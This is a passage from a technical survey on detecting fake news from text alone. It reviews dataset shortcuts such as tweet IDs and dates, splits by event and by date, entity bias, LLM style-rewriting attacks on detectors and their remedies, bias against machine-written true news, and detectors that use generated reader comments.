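Twitter numbers tweets roughly in posting order, so the first digits of a tweet's ID give an approximate date. For the 18-digit IDs of the mid-2010s, the first two digits place a tweet within about four weeks, and the first three within about three days. Pelrine and colleagues discarded the text, author and replies, and trained a random forest on those digits alone. A rough date should reveal almost nothing about whether a tweet is true, so the forest ought to have done no better than guessing.

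| Dataset | Guessing | First two digits | First three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 (four labels) | 25 | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| PolitiFact | 50.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| GossipCop | 49.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| PHEME (four labels) | 26.8 | 25.6 | 43.5 |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | 35.1 | 49.5 | 46.2 |

On Twitter15, a program given only three digits scored higher than a fine-tuned BERT given the whole tweet (77.5). On Twitter16, the program with three digits came close to the best published system, which scored 92.4. The PolitiFact result is less extreme, but a program given only the approximate month of a tweet still scored 27 points above chance.

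The experiment shows that anything that changes over time can predict the label in these datasets. It doesn't prove that RoBERTa relied on dates, because the language models never saw the IDs, but the words people use also change over time. In Twitter16, no tweet containing "Clinton" or "Trump" has the label "true". In Twitter15, every tweet containing either name is labelled as unverified or not a rumour, so a classifier can exclude half the labels when it sees one of those names.

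In Twitter16, the word "steve" almost guarantees the label "false" because the dataset contains 12 exact copies and five near-copies of one tweet about Steve Jobs being adopted. Jobs really was adopted, so the label presumably rests on some other detail. With a random split, a model gets credit for recognising these copies.

Such patterns arise when researchers collect the fake and true items from different periods. Pelrine and colleagues suggest replacing the true tweets with ones from about the same dates as the fakes, since true tweets are much easier to find. They also recommend running the ID test on any new dataset. On WNUT-2020, a collection for finding informative tweets about COVID-19, the ID digits predicted the labels no better than guessing, so the problem is avoidable.

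Pelrine later managed a much larger check. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) gathered 75 datasets and trained random forests on the date wherever a dataset included one. Few datasets had dates, and most of those that did passed. Twitter15 and Twitter16 failed badly, with the date alone giving an F1 above 80. GPT-4, which wasn't trained on either dataset and so couldn't learn which dates went with which labels, scored 66.5 and 55.8 on them without web search.

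They ran a similar test with each dataset's 40 most frequent words. In TruthSeeker2023, a large collection of tweets, nearly all tweets naming a politician are labelled "false", though the labels vary more for tweets mentioning Trump. Human reviewers also judged whether the claims in 29 datasets could be checked as written. "The senator said the earth is flat", for example, can't be checked without knowing which senator. At least half the claims couldn't be assessed without searching for more information. A text-only detector that scores well on such claims must be relying on memory, lucky guesses or shortcuts. In a parallel check by a language model, longer texts such as articles could be assessed more often.

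### Testing on an unseen event

In the PHEME dataset, each tweet belongs to a known news event, and journalists marked the rumours as true, false or unverified. Pelrine and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the five largest events. When they split the tweets at random, regardless of event, it scored 87.7, 21 points above the best earlier system. When they trained it on four events and tested it on the fifth, the January 2015 attack on the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo, its score fell to 29.0.

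All nine models scored between 24.2 and 36.5, roughly what guessing among three labels would give, and the smallest model did best. The larger ones had apparently learned the topics of the four training events. An earlier system by Cheng and colleagues scored 51.3. Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to its use of information beyond the text, although they describe its input as text. It was, however, trained on related tasks, such as recognising a post's stance towards a rumour.

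The size of RoBERTa's drop depends partly on the test, which used one event, one run per model and three labels. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) covers the easier task of deciding whether a PHEME post was a rumour at all, holding out each event in turn. BERT averaged 70.7, compared with 84.8 on random splits. That 14-point loss is still serious, but it is much smaller than RoBERTa's drop on Charlie Hebdo.

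*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) traces the problem to how researchers built these datasets. They often searched for posts by event and gave the whole event one label, without checking each post. Posts containing "paul walker", the name of an actor who died in a 2013 car crash, are therefore strongly associated with the label "true". This association helps a classifier only with other posts about the crash.

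### Splitting by date

A new article may be about an old event, a new one or a mixture, so splitting the data by date matches what a working detector faces more closely than holding out whole events does. Mu and colleagues sorted the posts in four rumour datasets by time, trained on the oldest 70%, validated on the next 10% and tested on the newest 20%.

In Twitter16 and the Weibo collection that Ramezani and colleagues also used, the rumours and non-rumours come from periods that do not overlap, so a single cut-off date can't give both labels to every part. Mu and colleagues therefore sorted and divided the posts for each label separately. They also counted the test posts that differed from a training post by at most about 20 characters. The scores are for BERT.

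| Dataset | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, split by date | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 35 of 149 | 3 of 148 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 26 of 83 | 6 of 82 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 181 of 1,161 | 39 of 1,161 |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 129 of 933 | 41 of 933 |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, BERT performs close to random guessing between the two labels on newer posts. Copied posts explain little of the drop from the random test. In the random Twitter15 test, BERT correctly labelled all 35 near-copies, but it also got 102 of the other 114 posts right, or 89%. Most of its advantage on the random test must come from looser overlaps, such as different posts about the same event or from the same month.

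Performance on the Weibo dataset hardly dropped under the chronological split, even though its rumours and non-rumours share no dates. This is possibly because the non-rumours come from Chinese news media and the rumours from posts that Weibo debunked. If the two kinds of source consistently differ in tone or style, a model could still use that difference as a shortcut, because a chronological split only removes shortcuts that stop working over time.

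The same test on articles is more informative about text-only detection. In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ordered 597 PolitiFact and 8,763 GossipCop articles by publication date and tested on the newest 20%. With only the article text, BERT reached an F1 of 81.7 on PolitiFact and 69.1 on GossipCop, while GPT-3.5 reached 77.9 and 56.6. Kim and colleagues don't report BERT's results on a random split of the same articles, so the effect of splitting by date on a text-only detector remains unknown. For the detectors that also used social data, splitting by date instead of at random lowered F1 by up to 8.6 points.

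Even after that loss, most of the social detectors beat BERT. Kim and colleagues' system, DAWN, reached 89.8 and 93.0. It links articles that the same users shared and gives less weight to links formed by late reposts, because early sharers tend to stick to either fake or real news. The split prevents DAWN from learning from future articles, but the test data include every repost up to the end of the test period, so DAWN can still use reposts made after a test article was published. BERT's scores are therefore the relevant ones for detection at publication.

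### Names that change sides

A detector can fail on new articles because the topics are new, or because a familiar name is no longer linked to real or fake news in the same way. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, call the second problem *entity bias*, where an entity is a named person, place or organisation. In their Weibo data, 97% of the items from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, compared with 33% in 2018. None of the eight earlier items that mentioned Lionel Messi were fake, but 89% of the 95 later ones were. The early counts are small (29 for Trump), which is part of the danger, because a few examples can be enough for a classifier to learn a rule that soon stops working.

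Zhu and colleagues' remedy, ENDEF, trains two models side by side. One receives only the names in an item and produces a score r(names). The other receives the full text and produces r(text). During training, the joint prediction is

p(fake) = σ(0.8 × r(text) + 0.2 × r(names)),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the detector judges a new item, the program drops the names model and uses σ(r(text)).

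The names model is meant to absorb the bias. If nearly all the training items about Trump are real, the names model learns to predict "real" for them, and the text model gains less by learning the same rule. The text model still has access to the names, so it can still use them. In training, the program also randomly deletes or masks some words or names.

ENDEF's gains are small but fairly consistent. Zhu and colleagues trained on items up to 2017 and tested on items from 2018. ENDEF raised BERT's macro-F1 from 76.0 to 77.1 on Weibo and from 78.7 to 79.7 on GossipCop. Across five detectors, the largest gain was 2.6 points. On ten months of data from a working Chinese detection system, with 40 real items for every fake, ENDEF raised BERT's macro-F1 by a relative 0.6%.

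The offline test is also slightly easier than real use. Zhu and colleagues drew the validation and test sets at random from the same recent period, so they used labelled items from 2018 to decide when to stop training. A deployed detector has no labels from the period in which it will be used.

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future*, avoided this by always validating on the quarter before the test quarter. Their method, FTT, groups past items into topics, measures each topic's share of the news in every quarter, and fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to those shares. News about China's college entrance exam, for instance, returns every spring. FTT then forecasts each topic's share in the coming quarter and gives training items on growing topics more weight in the loss.

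In tests on the four quarters of 2020, FTT raised BERT's average macro-F1 from 86.3 to 87.5, with most of the improvement in the last quarter. Simpler rules, such as giving more weight to the latest quarter or the same season in earlier years, brought no real gain. FTT can't forecast a topic that has never appeared, but it still helped slightly on new topics (from 87.3 to 88.5), perhaps because it reduces the weight of fading topics.

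Neither study shows how quickly a detector goes out of date if nobody retrains it. Hu and colleagues retrain every quarter and test each version only on the next quarter's news. *Drift Happens* (2026), a general study of machine learning, offers a way to measure the decline. Researchers train a version of the model on the data up to each period, test every version on every period, and arrange the scores in a grid. Each row shows how one version's scores change over time.

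### Adding other outlets' news from the same period

ENDEF and FTT change how a detector learns from old articles. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contradicted in Reliable, Replicated in Unreliable*, also give the detector recent news to compare with each new item. Their method, RUSR, assumes that people often publish fake news to promote an idea, and that unreliable outlets carry other stories promoting the same idea at about the same time. A fake story should therefore have little support in reliable outlets and many similar stories in unreliable ones.

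Their example is a false story from 2 November 2022, shortly before the US midterm elections, which said that Democrats put foreign aid ahead of the needs of American children. Three of 23 related items from unreliable outlets also suggested that Democrats were unfit to govern. They concerned Joe Biden's job performance, the party's falling approval and its losses in Florida.

Feng and colleagues define the task by the data available to a detector at a time t. The detector must classify items published at t or later using three collections from before t: news that fact-checkers have verified, news from reliable outlets, and news from unreliable outlets. Only the verified news has labels for individual items. For the rest, the detector has only the outlet's reputation.

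For each new item, RUSR finds up to five of the most frequent names and nouns. It then collects up to 30 of the most recent earlier items that share at least one of them. A pre-trained model converts every text to a list of numbers, and RUSR adds a code for how many days before the new item each earlier item appeared. Three small models then score the new item from 0 (fake) to 1 (real).

The content model uses only the item itself. The support model measures the cosine similarity between the item and each related story from a reliable outlet. It treats similarities above 0.7 or below −0.7 as strong, averages the strong and weak ones separately, and computes

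support = (0.9 × strong average + 0.1 × weak average + 1) ÷ 2.

With averages of 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.87, which points to real news. If the strong average is −0.8, the score is 0.15.

The outlier model looks at the unreliable outlets. It finds the five stories closest to the new item and computes the average distance, d(item). It does a similar calculation for each of those five neighbours, leaving out the other four, and averages the results to get d(neighbours). The score is

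outlier = (d(item) − d(neighbours) + 2) ÷ 4.

An item unusually close to its neighbours scores below 0.5, which counts as evidence that it is fake. Comparing it with its neighbours matters because stories on some subjects are all close together. Finally, each model votes "real" or "fake" with a weight equal to its accuracy on the validation set. A model with too little background doesn't vote.

No existing dataset had all three collections for the same period, so Feng and colleagues built one. It has 2,602 real and 3,253 fake items from PolitiFact and Snopes, dated January 2019 to October 2023, plus about 33,000 items from reliable outlets and 115,000 from unreliable ones. They ran a separate test for each quarter of 2022, validating on the previous quarter and training on everything older.

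RUSR's macro-F1 averaged 72.7. The best competitor, Emo, a text-only detector that uses the emotions in an item, averaged 71.3, and FTT averaged 68.4. If the verified items are spread evenly over the years, each quarter has about 300, so RUSR's lead over Emo amounts to four or five items per quarter. In the last quarter, a competitor that also used outside evidence scored 75.6, compared with RUSR's 74.5.

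Most of RUSR's performance comes from the item's own text. After joint training, the content model alone scored 72.1, compared with 72.7 for the full system. Removing the outlier model, the most original part, lowered the full system's score to 71.4, and removing the content model lowered it to 69.2. The other outlets' news seems to help mainly during training, when the three models share their first layers.

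Because the dataset was small, Feng and colleagues did not fine-tune the pre-trained model in any of the systems, so RUSR has not been compared with the kind of baseline that Pelrine and colleagues recommended. Some dates are also wrong, because Snopes did not provide publication dates and its items carry the date of the fact-check instead. For those items, the "earlier" news can include reports that came out after the story, possibly even refutations. With correct dates, RUSR could run when a story is published, but it would need a constantly updated feed from many outlets and is not a text-only method.

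### Claims newer than the models

The latest figures come from *LiveFact*, which replaces its questions every month to address drift. Its first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote the claims as real, fake or ambiguous, and people checked them. The 18 models in the main test weren't trained on these claims, but they received background and dated evidence, so the results don't measure text-only detection.

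*LiveFact* also checks for entity bias. It replaces the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones ("Trump" becomes "Wannetta") and records the share of a model's answers that change. It then multiplies that share by the drop in score to measure how much the model depends on what it has memorised about the names.

The best models labelled about 80% of the claims correctly when given evidence up to the day of the headline, and 82% when given three more days of evidence. The best result was 56% when the evidence ended three days before the event. Many of those correct labels may be guesses, since human reviewers judged that 84% of the claims could not be settled so early.

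A separate score therefore counts "ambiguous" as the right answer for any claim that the evidence can't settle. On the earliest evidence, Llama-3.3-70B was right only 24% of the time because it kept choosing "real" or "fake". Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy, 83%, slightly less than a program would get by always answering "ambiguous". But such a program would have a macro-F1 of only about 30, and GPT-5.2 reached 64, so the better models could identify some of the claims that the evidence could already settle.

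## Fake news rewritten in a different style

A text-only detector might classify an article by its claims or by its style. Ordinary test sets can't separate the two, because fake articles tend to come from sensational websites and true ones from sober newsrooms. Large language models allow a more direct test, because they can rewrite an article in a different style while keeping its claims largely the same. If the detector's verdict changes, it was relying on style.

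### Swapping the styles of true and fake news

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, ran this test on 13 detectors. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite every true article in the test set in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and every fake one in the style of CNN. A detector that associates tabloid writing with fake news should then make mistakes on both true and fake articles.

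The experiment used 450 articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 from GossipCop and 7,500 from LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), which contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Half the articles in each dataset are fake. For PolitiFact and GossipCop, Wu and colleagues trained on the oldest 80% of articles and tested on the newest 20%, which avoids some of the date problems described above. The figures are macro-F1 scores before and after the rewriting.

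| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| DualEmo (BERT plus measures of emotion) | 87.8 → 72.4 | 75.4 → 69.5 | 81.5 → 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5, no training on the data | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, no training on the data | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
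| SheepDog (described below) | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The ten detectors trained on these datasets lost 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop and 13 to 32 on LUN. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so RoBERTa's loss there amounts to about ten articles. The losses on GossipCop may be small because celebrity stories sound gossipy whether or not they are true, which would leave the detectors less of a difference in style to learn.

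The language models that were only asked a question about each article did even worse on PolitiFact and GossipCop. On a balanced test, a program that always gives the same answer scores a macro-F1 of 33. LLaMA2 scored 25.8 on GossipCop, which means it was wrong more often than right. The same would be expected from a detector that judged mainly by style when the styles had been swapped.

A real attack would probably be milder, because someone spreading fake news has no reason to rewrite other people's true stories in a tabloid style. These scores combine the fake stories that detectors missed with the true stories they wrongly flagged as fake. The second kind of error still matters because tabloids do publish true stories.

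### Training a detector to ignore style

Wu and colleagues' own detector, SheepDog, is a RoBERTa model with a different training procedure. Before training, GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each training article. One is sober ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and the other is lurid ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). All three versions should make the same claims, so they should get the same verdict. The loss has three parts:

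loss = L(label) + L(style) + L(reasons)

L(label) is the usual penalty for misclassifying the original article. L(style) is a penalty for giving different verdicts to different versions:

L(style) = ½ × [D(original, sober) + D(original, lurid)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. Suppose the model gives the original article a 0.9 probability of being fake. D is about 0.01 if the lurid version gets 0.85, and about 0.37 if it gets 0.5. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce D.

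For L(reasons), GPT-3.5 marks which of four faults apply to each fake training article: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion. True articles are treated as having none of these faults. SheepDog learns to predict the faults as well as the label, which is meant to make it focus on content, but it doesn't look up any sources. For an article promoting cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, the top reason it predicted was false and misleading information, which adds little to the verdict "fake".

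Nearly all of SheepDog's benefit comes from the rewritten articles. On the restyled PolitiFact test, its score fell from 81.0 to 80.7 when Wu and colleagues removed the reasons, and to 76.7 when they removed the rewritten articles, barely above plain RoBERTa's 76.2. On LUN, removing the reasons lowered the score from 85.6 to 84.8, and removing the rewritten articles lowered it to 53.3.

SheepDog's score on LUN also depends on the styles used in training. It scored about 86 when "sensational" was the only lurid style, but about 77 with "emotionally triggering". This suggests that it learned to ignore particular styles more than style in general.

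SheepDog beat RoBERTa by 11 points on LUN even when the test articles were not rewritten. Wu and colleagues explain that LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from the training set, so learning the training publishers' styles doesn't help. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets, so the explanation is uncertain.

GPT-3.5 does its work before and during training. After that, SheepDog needs only the article's text and can run at publication.

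*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes AdStyle, a method that searches for more difficult training styles. In each round, GPT-3.5 proposes 30 rewriting instructions. AdStyle tries each on 30 training articles, measures how close the detector comes to guessing, and gives GPT-3.5 the results for the next round. It keeps three instructions per round, favouring those that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. One called for "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror".

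On restyled PolitiFact articles, AUROC was 0.855 for an ordinary detector, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.940 for AdStyle. AdStyle's lead over SheepDog grew when Park and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data, with scores of 0.783 and 0.653. On GossipCop, with all the data, AdStyle led by only about 0.005. Its elaborate step for selecting instructions contributed little, since picking them at random from GPT-3.5's suggestions gave an average AUROC of 0.930 on PolitiFact.

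Unlike Wu and colleagues' attacks, each of Park and colleagues' attacks rewrites both true and fake articles in the style of one publisher, which removes the difference in style without reversing it. The ordinary detector's score fell from 0.936 to 0.855, still far above guessing, so it must have learned something besides style. That could be the content of the claims, or it could be names and topics, which rewriting leaves in place and which can also serve as shortcuts.

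### Changing the emotion

Two studies from 2026 change an article's emotion instead of imitating a publisher. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) hypothesized that true news tends to be more positive than fake news. They had a language model rewrite true articles to be negative and fake ones to be positive, and instructed it not to change any facts. RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. SheepDog lost 11.5 and 6.4 points, so training on varied styles gave only partial protection.

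Their hypothesis was wrong for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they tested without any training on the datasets. It had correctly flagged 267 fake GossipCop stories in their original form. It labelled 26 of them "real" after a positive rewrite, 34 after a negative one and 128 after a neutral one. It apparently treated strong emotion, whether positive or negative, as a sign of fake news and a neutral tone as a sign of truth.

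SheepDog made the opposite mistake. When Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote the GossipCop test set in a neutral tone, it caught 96% of the fake stories but also labelled 93% of the true ones as fake. Its training had included a neutral style, so an unfamiliar tone probably doesn't explain the errors. It may have picked up other traces of machine rewriting.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' remedy, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before training and again before classification. It scored 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles, compared with SheepDog's 83.0, and 78.3 on GossipCop, compared with 39.6. It also beat SheepDog on articles restyled to imitate publishers, 85.5 to 81.0. But AdSent is a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. The comparison doesn't include a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the original articles, so it is unclear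 how much of the improvement comes from neutralising them.

The rewriting also changed the facts in some articles. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with the originals, ten for each sentiment. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but only seven of the ten negative versions did, and most of the errors were altered quotations. The main attack made the true articles negative, so some articles labeled "true" in that test may have contained false quotations. A detector that flagged one of those would have been marked wrong.

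*Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite test articles with joy, anger, sadness or happiness. On PolitiFact, SheepDog's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.2% for anger and to 71.7% for happiness. Fake political stories often express negative emotion already, which may explain why anger lowered accuracy less. On GossipCop, SheepDog's accuracy hardly changed for any emotion.

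Guo and colleagues' own model adds background information that GPT-4o writes about each article. The model compares the background with the article by attention, then uses a *gate*, a learned number between 0 and 1, to mix the two:

combined = g × background + (1 − g) × article

A small g limits the effect of background that doesn't fit the rewritten article. On the happy PolitiFact articles, the model scored 75.6%, which is three or four more correct answers out of 90 than SheepDog. It did slightly worse on the angry ones. On LUN, it led by one to two points for every emotion.

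The background text also makes the test easier than real detection. GPT-4o writes it from the original article, not the emotional version. A platform that receives a rewritten fake story doesn't normally have the original, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o may also have learned from its training text how an old story turned out, in which case the background contains information from after the story was published.

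### Reversing a shortcut between training and testing

The experiments so far change the test articles but keep the original associations between label and style in the training data. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) controlled both the training and test data. They tested seven detectors on 16 datasets, looking at four possible shortcuts: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording.

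They first used classifiers to label every text for each of these traits. Then they chose training and test items so that the link between trait and truth reversed. For example, most fakes in the training set might be negative and most true items positive, with the opposite pattern in the test set. As a control, they trained on a random sample of the same size. These are the accuracies of DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT:

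| Reversed trait | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 → 85.0 | 47.6 → 57.1 |
| Style | 92.9 → 85.7 | 82.5 → 70.0 |
| Topic | 100.0 → 94.3 | 88.2 → 85.3 |
| Perplexity | 97.1 → 77.1 | 79.1 → 25.6 |

Perplexity hurt detection the most on both datasets, although it has nothing to do with truth and a human reader would hardly notice it. The test sets seem small. The GossipCop figures for perplexity match 34 and 11 correct answers out of 43, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

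In a second series of tests, Wan and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B to add the traits. It rewrote texts to be positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex in their word choice, or to imitate writers of different ages and genders. Wan and colleagues again paired each trait with one label in training and the other in testing. Their remedy, SMF, has the language model rewrite each text again before training and testing, as a paraphrase, a factual summary or a version with the trait neutralised. The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy over all 16 datasets, with the best of the three rewrites in the last column. DeBERTa's accuracy in an ordinary test was 80.2%.

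| Added trait | Reversed in the test | With SMF |
|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 36.2 (summary) |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 45.4 (summary) |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7 | 52.5 (paraphrase) |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 (paraphrase) |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 72.2 (neutral) |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 72.8 (neutral) |

Wan and colleagues gave the detector a nearly perfect but misleading clue in training and then reversed it for the test, so a detector that relied only on that clue would score close to zero. An accuracy of 6% therefore doesn't mean that a detector would get 94% of real news wrong. It shows how readily a classifier relies on an easy clue instead of the content. After training on the data with added sentiment, DeBERTa even became better at recognising sentiment in unrelated texts. The imitations of age and gender had little effect because LLaMA did them so badly that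 human judges could hardly tell which age or gender was intended.

SMF's relative gains make its improvements sound larger than they are. One detector's 838% gain was a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. Even with SMF, DeBERTa was wrong more often than right for general rewriting and sentiment, and where the added trait had done no harm, SMF lowered its score by a point or two. Combining two rewrites helped further on a dataset of tweets about vaccines, where DeBERTa reached 69% under reversed sentiment, compared with 58% for the summary alone. SMF requires running a language model on every new article, but it needs no information from after publication.

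Wan and colleagues conclude that detectors based on prompting large language models are robust, because Mistral and LLaMA-3 lost at most about six points. But these models were not trained on the manipulated data, so they could not have learned the misleading clue. They also started at only 54% and 59%. In Wu and colleagues' test, prompted models lost more than trained ones on PolitiFact and GossipCop, which suggests that they already associate certain styles with fake news.

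### True stories written by a machine

The same reliance on surface features can make a detector flag true stories as fake because a machine wrote them. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of five language models as detectors, using human-written true news, human-written fake news and fake news from ChatGPT. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories and tested the detectors on the paraphrases.

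On GossipCop, the large version of RoBERTa detected 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of the human-written ones. It recognised 81% of the original true stories as true, but only 24% of the paraphrased ones. Across all ten models and both datasets, GossipCop and PolitiFact, accuracy on the paraphrased true stories ranged from 24% to 60%.

The training data made this error likely because every machine-written article in it was fake, so machine authorship perfectly predicted the label "fake". When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true stories to the training set, RoBERTa's accuracy on such stories rose from 24% to 91%, and every model reached at least 87% on both datasets. Recognition of human-written fakes also improved in 19 of 20 cases. The bias therefore depends on the detector's training data, though Su and colleagues caution that other data and models might give different results.

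*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors trained only on human-written articles also do well on machine-written fakes, but not the other way round. It recommends keeping the share of machine-written news lower in training than in the news the detector will face. The share it will face is hard to know in advance and changes over time.

Machine-written text now appears in ordinary journalism. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled as AI-written 188 of the 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces in a test set from 10 and 11 November 2026. A detector with the bias Su and colleagues described could therefore raise many false alarms, although the figure isn't an estimate of how common such articles are. Labels from Claude Fable 5.2, a current language model, matched Pangram's on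 97.6% of the articles. Machine authorship evidently leaves marks that a classifier can learn whenever they correlate with its training labels.

The mistake can also affect people who need to be heard. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detection during disasters, points out that a genuine victim may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar, while a person can start a false rumour without a language model. As *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) argues, labelling a text only "real" or "fake" confuses its source with its truth.

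### When only the facts are false

Style can still help detect careless fakes. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 87 on unaltered PolitiFact articles, and many people who copy or invent a hoax won't bother to disguise it. But disguising one now takes only a single instruction to a language model. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that attacks on content increasingly separate the deceptive meaning from surface cues that detectors can recognise. An article may still need checking if its style is lurid, but a sober style doesn't make it trustworthy.

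Removing the influence of style doesn't give a detector knowledge of the facts. Wan and colleagues built two of their datasets by turning questions and answers into short statements, half of them with a plausible wrong answer. One true statement gives December 1972 as the last time anyone was on the moon, and a false version with another date would have the same style, topic and sentiment. On these datasets, the detectors did only slightly better than guessing. News articles can provide more evidence than single sentences, such as missing sources or claims that contradict each other, but a well-made fake may have neither.

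*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fakes of this kind. A small language model rewrites a real article in the same neutral news style but changes the facts by swapping names, altering numbers or dates, reversing an outcome, inventing a cause or adding false details. In one example, the original says the cause of an explosion is not yet known, while the fake blames a badly sealed gas line and attributes this claim to a city inspector.

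RADAR's detector searches about 811,000 news articles for the three passages most similar to the article it is checking, then classifies the article and passages together. Training runs for five rounds. In each round, the generator writes 500 fakes, the detector trains on them and on 500 real articles, and a language model produces feedback on what made the fakes detectable. The generator uses this feedback to write better fakes in the next round.

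The resulting detector beat other trained detectors and general-purpose language models, all with access to retrieved articles. It also transferred better to fakes from a generator not used in its training. Retrieval improved performance when either the generator or the detector used it.

These results leave two problems for early detection. First, all the fakes come from a language model while the real articles come from news outlets, so the detector could learn to recognise machine-written text, as Su and colleagues' detectors did. Including truthful articles rewritten by a language model would test for this. Second, Ma and colleagues search news from the same range of dates as the test articles, without requiring each passage to be older than the article being checked. They remove exact copies and anything from the article's own outlet, but a later report from another outlet could still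 reveal the real cause of the explosion, and there may be no such report in the first minutes after the explosion.

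## Generating the reader reactions that do not exist yet

In the first minutes after an article is published, a detector may have no other reports or reader comments to use. Comments would be useful because a reader may recognise an old photograph or know one of the people involved. Several groups of researchers have therefore used a model to predict the comments. The detector then classifies the article together with the predicted comments.

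### Learning from past responses

*Neural User Response Generator* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes TCNN-URG, an early system of this kind. It is designed for cases where only the article's text is available at detection time, but researchers have readers' responses to older articles.

TCNN, the part that processes the article, is a two-level convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides small filters along a sequence, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring items, so it can detect a telling phrase wherever it occurs. TCNN represents the text at both the word and sentence levels, so it can pick up both the wording and how the article develops.

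URG, the user response generator, is a *conditional variational autoencoder*. During training, one half of it (the encoder) compresses a real response and its article into a short code, z. The other half (the decoder) tries to rebuild the response from the article and z. Readers respond to the same article differently, and z captures the difference, for example between a doubtful reader and an angry one. Training reduces a loss with two terms:

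loss = −ln p(response | article, z) + D(q(z | article, response), p(z | article))

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the response badly. In the second, q is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for this response, and p is the distribution that the program draws from when it has no response. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in SheepDog, and including it in the loss keeps q and p close. For a new article, the program draws random codes from p, and the decoder turns each one into a plausible response. The classifier then uses these responses along with the article.

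Qian and colleagues describe past responses as "soft semantic labels". Unlike the label "fake", a comment can contain the reason an article is fake, such as a photograph that comes from a different war. Training on comments therefore gives the system more information per article than training on labels alone. On a public dataset and a larger one that Qian and colleagues collected, TCNN-URG beat earlier detectors that used only article text.

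The method meets the strict definition of early detection as long as all the responses used in training are older than the article. It needs no reactions to the new article, and its generator has learned only from those older responses. Later systems replaced this generator with large language models, which write far better comments but were also trained on much text from outside the experiment.

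### Thirty role-played readers

*Let Silence Speak* (Nan, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to simulate readers. Its system, GenFEND, has 30 reader profiles, one for each combination of two genders, five age bands and three levels of education. For every article, the model writes one short comment per profile. GPT-3.5 wrote the English comments, and GLM-4, a Chinese language model, wrote the Chinese ones.

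The profiles should include people who rarely comment in real life. Someone with a science degree might recognize that a health story is misleading but never reply to it. Nan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess the profiles of real commenters and found that the comments on an average article covered only 7 of the 30 profiles on Weibo21, a Chinese dataset, and 3 on GossipCop.

GenFEND converts each comment to a list of numbers and groups the comments in three ways: by gender, by age and by education. It averages the comments in each group and combines the averages, giving more weight to groups whose comments are closer to the article. This produces one summary for each of the three groupings. A gate then mixes them:

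reaction = a(gender) × gender summary + a(age) × age summary + a(education) × education summary

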